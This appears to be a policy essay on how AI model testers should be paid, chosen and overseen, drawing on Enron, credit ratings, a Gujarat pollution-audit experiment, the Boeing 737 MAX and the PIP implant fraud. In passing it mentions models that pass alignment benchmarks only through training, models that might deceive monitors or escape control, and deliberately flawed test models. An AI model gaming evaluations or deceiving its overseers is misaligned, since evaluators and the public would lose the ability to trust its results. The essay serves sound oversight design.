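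Lack of access has probably held METR back more than lack of money or skill. In an online discussion of its early work, METR's side argued that companies' reluctance to share models and information limited testing more than any lack of capacity at METR. METR has an interest in saying so, but its later record supports the claim. When four companies gave it their internal models and private information in early 2026, it produced a broad assessment of risks across the industry within months. Many of the same people had been available before the companies granted this access. METR says the access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

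### Do evaluators lend developers credibility?

METR worried early on that people would assume it was overseeing AI companies and would raise the alarm if something was badly wrong. It had tried out informal tests with OpenAI, Anthropic and others before they released models, and the companies had given it credits and some private access. When outsiders began to describe this as auditing, METR responded that it had no formal arrangements of that kind.

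Developers could use the disclaimer too. An Anthropic employee argued online that no outside organisation could yet carry out a strong audit, and cited METR's statement as evidence. A critic replied that METR had said it was keen to try but had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could have provided that access. The critic had the better argument, because a company can't reasonably cite a lack of capable auditors as a reason to withhold access if withholding access helped cause that lack.

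Gyges thinks the embedded team has made the problem worse because METR is a "fig leaf" that lets Anthropic claim to have oversight, which weakens the case for a real regulator. This could happen even if everything METR publishes is true, since a legislator who hears that evaluators are already inside Anthropic may not learn about the redactions. So far, though, METR's work seems to have had the opposite effect. NPR reports that METR's November assessment raised fears about AI that builds more powerful AI, and that some people in the field have called for new regulation of the practice.

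In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can do this kind of auditing yet. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established rules. AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could check in the same way, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to pass. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue about what it means and work out what the standards should be.

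This is a strong objection to relying on redacted reports, and it comes from someone whose employer writes them. If the science were settled, METR could say that Anthropic had passed a known test, and readers would lose little by not seeing the details. At present, METR's conclusions depend heavily on its staff's judgement. Even an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would be asking the public to trust its staff's judgement whenever Anthropic redacted the evidence.

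## Lessons from auditing: Enron, credit ratings and an experiment in Gujarat

METR refuses money from AI companies, but financial auditors usually take fees from the companies they audit. Researchers have studied the effects of this arrangement for decades. The clearest evidence comes from pollution testing in western India, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, then had other people repeat the measurements.

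### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, hid large debts in partnerships that did not appear in its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it could have lost both kinds of work. Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, so its staff were partly checking their colleagues' work.

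In February 2001 people at Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One worry was that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, was also earning money from one of the partnerships. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that Andersen could manage the risks, and decided to stay. In August an Enron whistle-blower, Sherron Watkins, told Andersen about her concerns, and in December Enron went bankrupt.

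The $52 million in fees from Enron was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, far below the 10 or 15 per cent that usually counts as a warning sign. But the fees mattered much more to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. A rule based on the whole firm's income would have missed the conflict, and could also miss one in a large testing company where a single team works mainly for one AI developer.

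In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The firm gave up its American licences, and rivals bought most of its business. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then Andersen's reputation was beyond repair, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

### What Congress changed

The U.S. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Until then, accountants had mostly regulated themselves. A part-time oversight board had existed since 1978, but it was dominated by audit firms and had little authority, according to Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014).

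Congress banned auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and internal auditing. An auditor can still sell a client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it first.

Other rules limit personal ties. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. But the firm can keep the same client for decades. Congress ordered a study of making firms rotate too, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted to prohibit the auditors' new overseer from requiring it.

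Congress also took the choice of auditor away from managers. A committee of directors, who may not accept consulting fees from the company, now hires and supervises the auditor. These directors have less reason than the finance chief to want flattering accounts, but they still pay the auditor with the company's money.

The new overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets standards and inspects audits. For deliberate or repeated violations, it can fine a firm up to $15 million or stop it from auditing listed companies. Only two of its five board members are auditors. Listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't cut its payment. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial regulator, appoints the board and approves its rules and budget.

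### Did audits get better?

Company accounts seem to have become more reliable after 2002. Coates and Srinivasan, who reviewed more than 120 studies, report that the share of detected frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Of 1,233 small audit firms, 607 stopped auditing listed companies, and these firms had generally done worse work than those that stayed. Services other than auditing made up about 51 per cent of what clients paid their auditors in 2002 and 21 per cent in 2005.

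Showing that the Act caused the improvement is much harder. Nearly every large listed company came under the new rules at once, so researchers had no similar group to compare them with. Stock exchanges also tightened their rules, and the scandals had frightened directors. Some of the best comparisons use a requirement on internal controls that applied only to companies worth more than $75 million. Companies just above that limit reported their profits more cautiously than companies just below it. But this finding has little bearing on who should choose or pay an auditor.

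Coates and Srinivasan found little evidence in the research that auditors' fees for consulting and other services made company accounts worse, which weakens the case for banning such work. But studies of ordinary companies could easily miss an effect that matters only in a rare fraud like Enron's. The audit fee alone may also give an auditor enough reason to please a client, in which case banning consulting would leave much of the conflict in place.

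The results of the PCAOB's inspections are also hard to interpret. Inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong (PCAOB, 2026). They found problems in 39 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2024, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). At the four largest firms, the rate of serious deficiencies was 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that progress would normally slow as the rate approached zero, but here it accelerated.

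The inspectors had changed too. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes the board and inspection programme as "mostly reconstituted". Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB has new leaders and a smaller budget, and that the Trump administration is pressing it to regulate less. In other countries, the number of listed-company audits with at least one problem has risen since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

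Inspectors still find faults, however. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives deficiency rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton, both smaller firms. The published rates can't show whether the biggest firms improved or their inspectors became more lenient. A second team could help settle this by reinspecting some of the same audits. The PCAOB doesn't need any company's goodwill, but it depends on the government that appoints its board.

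### Credit ratings: the seller pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Until the 1970s, investors paid for these ratings. Since then, the issuer (the company or bank that sells the debt) has usually paid. Everyone can now see the ratings for free, but the agency has a reason to please the issuer.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them to cautious buyers such as pension funds. A bank that disliked one rating agency's preliminary view could take the deal to another. Agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that soon lost much of their value.

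The agencies also made honest mistakes, particularly about the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies suggesting that mistakes were not the whole explanation. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake.

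In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their ratings up front. This stopped banks from refusing to pay for ratings they disliked, but the agencies still wanted the banks' future business. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rate. The Senate had voted to create a board that would assign agencies to rate some new securities, but the final Act required only a study of the idea, and issuers still choose and pay the largest agencies.

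### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when the client no longer controls the choice of auditor or the payment.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and sent the results to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. An auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, which was stricter than the American limit for audit partners.

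Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

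Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely auditors' readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

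Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old rules. This allowed Duflo and colleagues to compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows the share of readings for particles in chimney smoke that fell just within the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it:

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
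|---|---:|---:|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

A reading in that range makes a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did.

Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the researchers had not simply found more honest auditors.

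About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

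The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when plants were less than 50 per cent over the limit.

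Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomly assign it separately from the other rules. They also doubt that some of the rules would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would weigh the risk of being caught by a repeat check against the business they could win by being lenient.

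The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the people checking them. The central fund was raised for the study, so the results don't show whether plants or taxpayers would have kept paying. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

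### When honesty pays

The financial side of an auditor's choice can be put in one line. An auditor has good reason to report honestly when

p × L > F

Here, p is the chance that someone detects a false report, L is what the auditor would then lose, and F is the future fees that an honest report puts at risk.

Suppose a tester finds a serious fault in a developer's chatbot. The tester expects to earn $400,000 a year in profit from this developer for the next five years, or $2 million. It thinks there is an even chance that the developer will hire someone else if it reports the fault, so F is $1 million. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone will discover a false report, which would cost the tester $8 million in fines and lost work. The expected loss from lying is 5 per cent of $8 million, or $400,000. This is less than F, so the tester does better by hiding the fault.

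If a public fund assigns the tester and pays it a fixed fee, the developer has no say in the tester's next job. F then falls to zero, and honesty is more profitable than lying even though the chance of detection is the same. But if the developer secretly offered the tester $500,000 for a clean report, lying would become more profitable again, because the bribe exceeds the expected loss of $400,000.

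Repeat checks would help with that. If the fund retests 20 per cent of chatbots and always catches a false report when it does, the total chance of detection rises to 24 per cent. The expected loss is then $1.92 million, and the developer would have to offer more than that:

| Arrangement | Expected loss from lying (p × L) | Gain from lying | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
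| A central fund assigns and pays | $400,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Central fund, with a secret offer | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Central fund and repeat checks, with a secret offer | $1,920,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, repeat checks would be enough even if the developer still paid, because $1.92 million is more than $1 million. But if a reputation for leniency brought the tester another $1 million of work from other developers, the gain from lying would be $2 million, and the checks would no longer be enough.

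A tester paid a fixed fee from a central fund could still save money by writing a clean report without running the tests. If there is no chance of detection, even a small saving makes this worthwhile. The fund therefore needs both money to pay for the work and a way to check it.

The penalty can also be smaller than it looks. Coates and Srinivasan cite research that found companies did not switch auditors after bad inspection reports, so an auditor caught doing poor work may keep most of its clients. The person who decides what to report may also bear only a small part of the loss. The Enron scandal helped destroy the company's auditor, which had about 85,000 employees, but the partner in charge of the account had more to gain than most of them from keeping Enron as a client.

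The condition assumes that auditors know when they are lying. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, argued in 1997 that auditors who are closely involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try. Bigger fines would do little to correct a bias that auditors don't notice. But the Gujarat results suggest that many auditors there knew their reports were false, since the same firms reported differently under different rules.

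### Where AI testing differs

Forty-two audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants in the experiment's first year. Far fewer organisations can examine an unreleased AI model in depth, and a random draw among them might assign biologists to test for cyber attacks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn about a client, which would suit work inside a developer. Random assignment could work well for simpler jobs, such as running a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

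A small pool of testers also makes it harder to punish bad work. Investors could manage without 607 of the weakest small audit firms, but a regulator that banned METR might find nobody to replace its teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. If testers expect to escape a ban for this reason, L is lower and they have less incentive to be honest.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke a tester's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Pooled funding is one such method, but the Gujarat experiment combined it with random assignment and repeat checks, so the results don't show whether pooled funding would work alone.

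Repeat checks are harder to interpret when testers disagree about methods. The auditors and the engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, so there were few innocent explanations for results that consistently differed in one direction. By contrast, OpenAI and Epoch AI got very different FrontierMath scores for o3, but neither was necessarily dishonest. Bonuses for agreeing with a repeat check could also push all testers to adopt the same method, including its faults.

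AI products also change quickly. The median repeat check under Gujarat's new rules took place ten days after the audit, and a developer could change its chatbot several times in that period. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Unlike a factory's smoke, however, an AI model can be copied exactly and saved. A second tester could examine the same version months later, as long as the developer supplied the right copy.

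The lack of a true value to check test results against is a harder problem. The concentration of particles in a chimney is a physical quantity, which Gujarat limited by law to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. But nobody knows the true chance that a model will deceive its developer, so repeating a test may show only that two testers agree.

Testers could be given some cases with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, a regulator could include one of AuditBench's deliberately flawed models among a tester's ordinary assignments and see whether the tester finds the flaw. A miss would not prove dishonesty, because the tester's methods might be too weak, but buyers would want to know about either problem.

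Even an accurate test may not make a product safer. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI developer will have a similar reason to act on a bad result only if ignoring it would be expensive, for instance because a regulator could delay the model's release or customers would go elsewhere.

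## Lessons from certification: Boeing and breast implants

Gujarat's auditors came from outside the factories they tested, but American aviation relies heavily on insiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether a new aircraft is safe enough to sell, lets Boeing's employees approve much of Boeing's design work. Flying became far safer over the decades that the FAA did this, which makes aviation the strongest precedent for relying on AI developers' own experts. But the same system approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in less than five months, killing all 346 people on board. Europe uses outside certifiers for medical devices, but one of them visited a French factory for years without noticing that the factory was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone.

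### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

A manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply to a new aircraft and how it will show that the design meets them. The FAA then decides which of the many resulting tasks to keep and which to delegate to the manufacturer. Boeing's engineers design each part, test it and write up the evidence. For delegated tasks, another Boeing employee, called an authorised representative, judges on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA is supposed to review this work before it certifies the aircraft, looking most closely at the riskiest parts. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the FAA remains responsible for the result.

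The FAA has delegated work like this for more than 50 years, and other countries' regulators do it too. The FAA has too few staff to check every part of every aircraft, and hiring enough would be expensive. Boeing's engineers also know their own aircraft better than any official could. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

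The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Between 2005 and 2009, it switched to authorising the company, and Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives. These representatives dealt with the FAA through Boeing's managers, partly to spare the agency's experts a stream of enquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was "no longer there".

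The FAA meant to hand over routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. To do that, it had to know which parts of an aircraft were new.

### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air in Indonesia, it did so more than 20 times.

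Boeing designed MCAS for fast, tight turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on these changes. According to Courthouse News, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told investigators they did not.

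Boeing's representatives knew things that could have alerted them. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, traced several cases:

| When | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumes 4 seconds. | Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
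| 2013 | Staff chose to present MCAS as part of an existing system, fearing that a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. | No evidence that the representative passed this on |
| 2016 | A representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what a faulty sensor would do | Boeing made minor changes, and the representative did not tell the FAA |

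Staying silent did not always break a rule. The representatives' job was to decide whether the design complied with the regulations, and the company could keep a worrying fact to itself if it didn't amount to a violation. But in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA training officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

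Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had initially kept the right to review MCAS, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that it handed final approval to Boeing late in the process. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed the software in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

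An international team of aviation regulators examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team found that descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and that the safety analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. It believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS. The team had the benefit of hindsight, but the reliance on a single sensor was easy to understand for anyone who had all the information.

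The FAA's Boeing office was poorly equipped to put that picture together. Its 45 staff included 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and there were more than 60 Boeing representatives for each engineer. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work, and the FAA as a whole had very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS. When a regulator depends on the manufacturer to point out what is new, it delegates its most important decision, no matter how many other tasks it keeps.

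### Pressure on Boeing's engineers

In November 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme later told congressional staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. The inspector general also found evidence of pressure on Boeing's representatives in the same period, although Insurance Journal notes that none of those findings related directly to the MAX.

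Taking a concern to the FAA was awkward. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a representative first had to try to settle a question inside Boeing. The representative could contact the FAA directly only with technical questions about how to satisfy a documented FAA requirement, and then had to send Boeing a summary of the conversation.

The FAA had problems too. In a survey of its aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy people may have been more likely to do so. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also documented cases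 in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for instance on protecting the 787 from lightning. When managers ignore their experts like this, hiring them does little good.

### The case for delegation

American aviation has a strong safety record under delegation. In the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 per cent. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, though critical, concluded that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is engaged and supervises it properly.

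The record can't show that delegation made flying safer, because pilot training, engines and collision warnings improved over the same decades, and independent investigators published the causes of crashes so that everyone could learn from them. The American figures also exclude both MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Still, a regulator can rely heavily on a maker's employees for a long time without disaster, and no one can yet say the same about AI. To take all the work back, the regulator would also have needed thousands more engineers, and the best candidates would probably have come from Boeing.

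The House committee's staff thought past success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent enough to assume that an aircraft that met the rules was safe.

### What has changed at Boeing since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the representatives a manufacturer appoints. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA can't delegate the safety assessment of a critical system until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also prohibits interference with representatives and protects their right to talk to the FAA.

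Enforcement had been mild. Boeing had paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement that covered, among other things, representatives who promoted its interests instead of the FAA's. It later failed to meet some of its obligations under that agreement and paid further penalties. These included $1.21 million to settle two cases alleging that it had unduly pressured or interfered with representatives, according to HSToday. Boeing's gross profit had reached nearly $20 billion in 2018, so these penalties were not much of a deterrent.

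The Act also created a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The Air Current reports that the FAA panel credited Boeing with reorganising the management of its representatives in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. But across more than 250 interviews, the panel still heard some employees, including representatives, question whether they could report problems without retaliation.

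Boeing has meanwhile regained a separate power, to certify each finished aircraft as safe to fly. The FAA had withdrawn this power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The agency said this freed inspectors to watch earlier stages of production (FAA, 2025). After eight months in which Boeing's weeks and the FAA's produced similar findings, the agency let Boeing issue all of these certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

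The trial was a sensible way to restore trust, because it compared Boeing's work with the FAA's on similar aircraft from the same factories. But it tested whether Boeing could spot a badly built aircraft. MCAS was a bad design that Boeing built as intended, and alternate weeks of final inspections would not have revealed it. Boeing's production has also needed oversight. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the inspector general cited the accident when he opened a new audit of the FAA's oversight in November.

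Boeing certified the MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft under the rule on changed products. That rule focuses review mainly on the parts that change, so reviewers can miss the combined effect of many changes. The inspector general recommended updating the rule in 2021, and the office's website still lists that recommendation as open.

### The certifier that missed the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French company that sold breast implants around the world. In Europe, a "notified body" rather than a government agency approves an implant before it goes on sale. A notified body is a certifier authorised by a national government, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it. PIP's was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company whose only financial interest in PIP was its fees.

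A 1993 EU directive required TÜV Rheinland to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and return periodically to check that PIP was following its approved procedures. TÜV Rheinland could also make unannounced visits and order product tests, but the directive did not say whether or how often it should do either. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits, all announced. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

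PIP had approval for one medical-grade gel but filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had staff hide the evidence before the certifier came. French government inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, around 300,000 women had received them.

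A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, denied liability, arguing that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done what the rules required. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, said the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

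French courts disagreed for years. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent. By then, Germany's highest civil court had also accepted, in another PIP case, that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. A certifier deciding in 2005 how closely to check a manufacturer could not have known whether it would ever be held liable for carelessness.

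### How the EU tightened the rules

In 2013 the EU began sending joint teams of national and European officials to check the certifiers. A 2017 regulation, which took effect in 2021, required certifiers to visit manufacturers every year, make a surprise visit at least once every five years, and test product samples. Lead auditors generally had to leave a client after three years.

For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, certifiers also had to check under the regulation, where appropriate, that purchases of materials matched the number of finished products. A company that sells 100,000 implants, each holding 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, the certifier can tell without cutting any open that most of the implants contain something else.

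Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, so the conflict of interest remains. The stricter requirements also created a queue, because fewer certifiers qualified and each device took longer to review. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices, in some cases until the end of 2028. Tougher oversight needs more skilled people, and the EU had not trained enough of them before it tightened the rules.

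### Knowledge without protection, separation without inspection

Boeing's representatives had knowledge that the FAA lacked, and at least one saw the danger of repeated activation two years before the first crash. But they answered to Boeing's managers, had no clear duty to pass on such worries, and had reason to fear doing so. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company in another country, and its auditors did not depend on PIP for promotion, but they did not look at the gel or the invoices.

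Swapping the two arrangements would not have solved either problem. An outside certifier that visited Boeing once a year by appointment would have been even less likely than the FAA to understand MCAS. But a few protected insiders at PIP might have ended the fraud quickly, since the staff who hid the silicone knew what it was. Surprise inspections work well against that sort of deception but are poor at finding a mistaken assumption about how fast pilots react. Finding such a mistake takes someone who understands the design and is free to question it.

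### What an AI regulator would need

AI law has no equivalent of Boeing's authorised representatives, though a developer's safety staff already do similar work for their employer. A regulator that wanted to rely on these staff would first need its own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit such experts and get access to leading models. The FAA's experience suggests that the regulator's experts must also know each developer's systems well enough to notice what has changed, and that their managers must back them.

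The regulator would then have to decide which judgements never to delegate. It could let a developer's staff certify that a hospital chatbot refuses to write slurs, but judge for itself whether the underlying model can deceive the people monitoring it. It would also have to take back a delegated task when the product changed, as Boeing's MCAS flight-control software did. This matters more for AI than for aircraft, because developers update AI products often and can describe each update as minor.

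Delegated staff would need a direct line to the regulator, a duty to report serious doubts even when no rule has been broken, and protection from dismissal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI provides part of this by protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks. But it protects people who choose to report, and Boeing's representatives needed a duty that made reporting routine. Outside teams such as METR's could also hear such concerns if developers let employees talk to them freely.

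Finally, the regulator would need to check that a developer doesn't have one version of a model tested and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel. Substitution is easier to detect with AI than with implants, because a short digital fingerprint calculated from a model's file changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could compare the fingerprints of the tested model and the one serving customers. The inspector could also compare the developer's use of computing power with the training runs it has declared, which is the equivalent of reading PIP's invoices. Neither check would catch every change to the filters and other software around the model, and both require access to the developer's machines.

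Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an AI audit can offer. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. For now, an AI regulator that delegated its work would have to trust developers not to deceive their auditors as PIP did.

A regulator could at least test its trust in a developer's staff more rigorously than the FAA did. The staff and a government team could examine identical copies of one model, each without seeing the other's results. If the staff repeatedly missed serious faults that the government team found, the regulator could take the work back before the next release.

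## Who should set the rules for testers: the developers' planned standards body and the alternatives

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would set safety standards for advanced AI models and decide who is qualified to audit them. No government agency would oversee this body, whereas the FAA could always refuse to certify a Boeing aircraft, however much of the work it had delegated. The companies are basing their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members.

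### What the three companies are planning

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test AI models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and very good staff.

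The Trump administration was considering a similar regulator that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The three companies also wanted federal oversight at first. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

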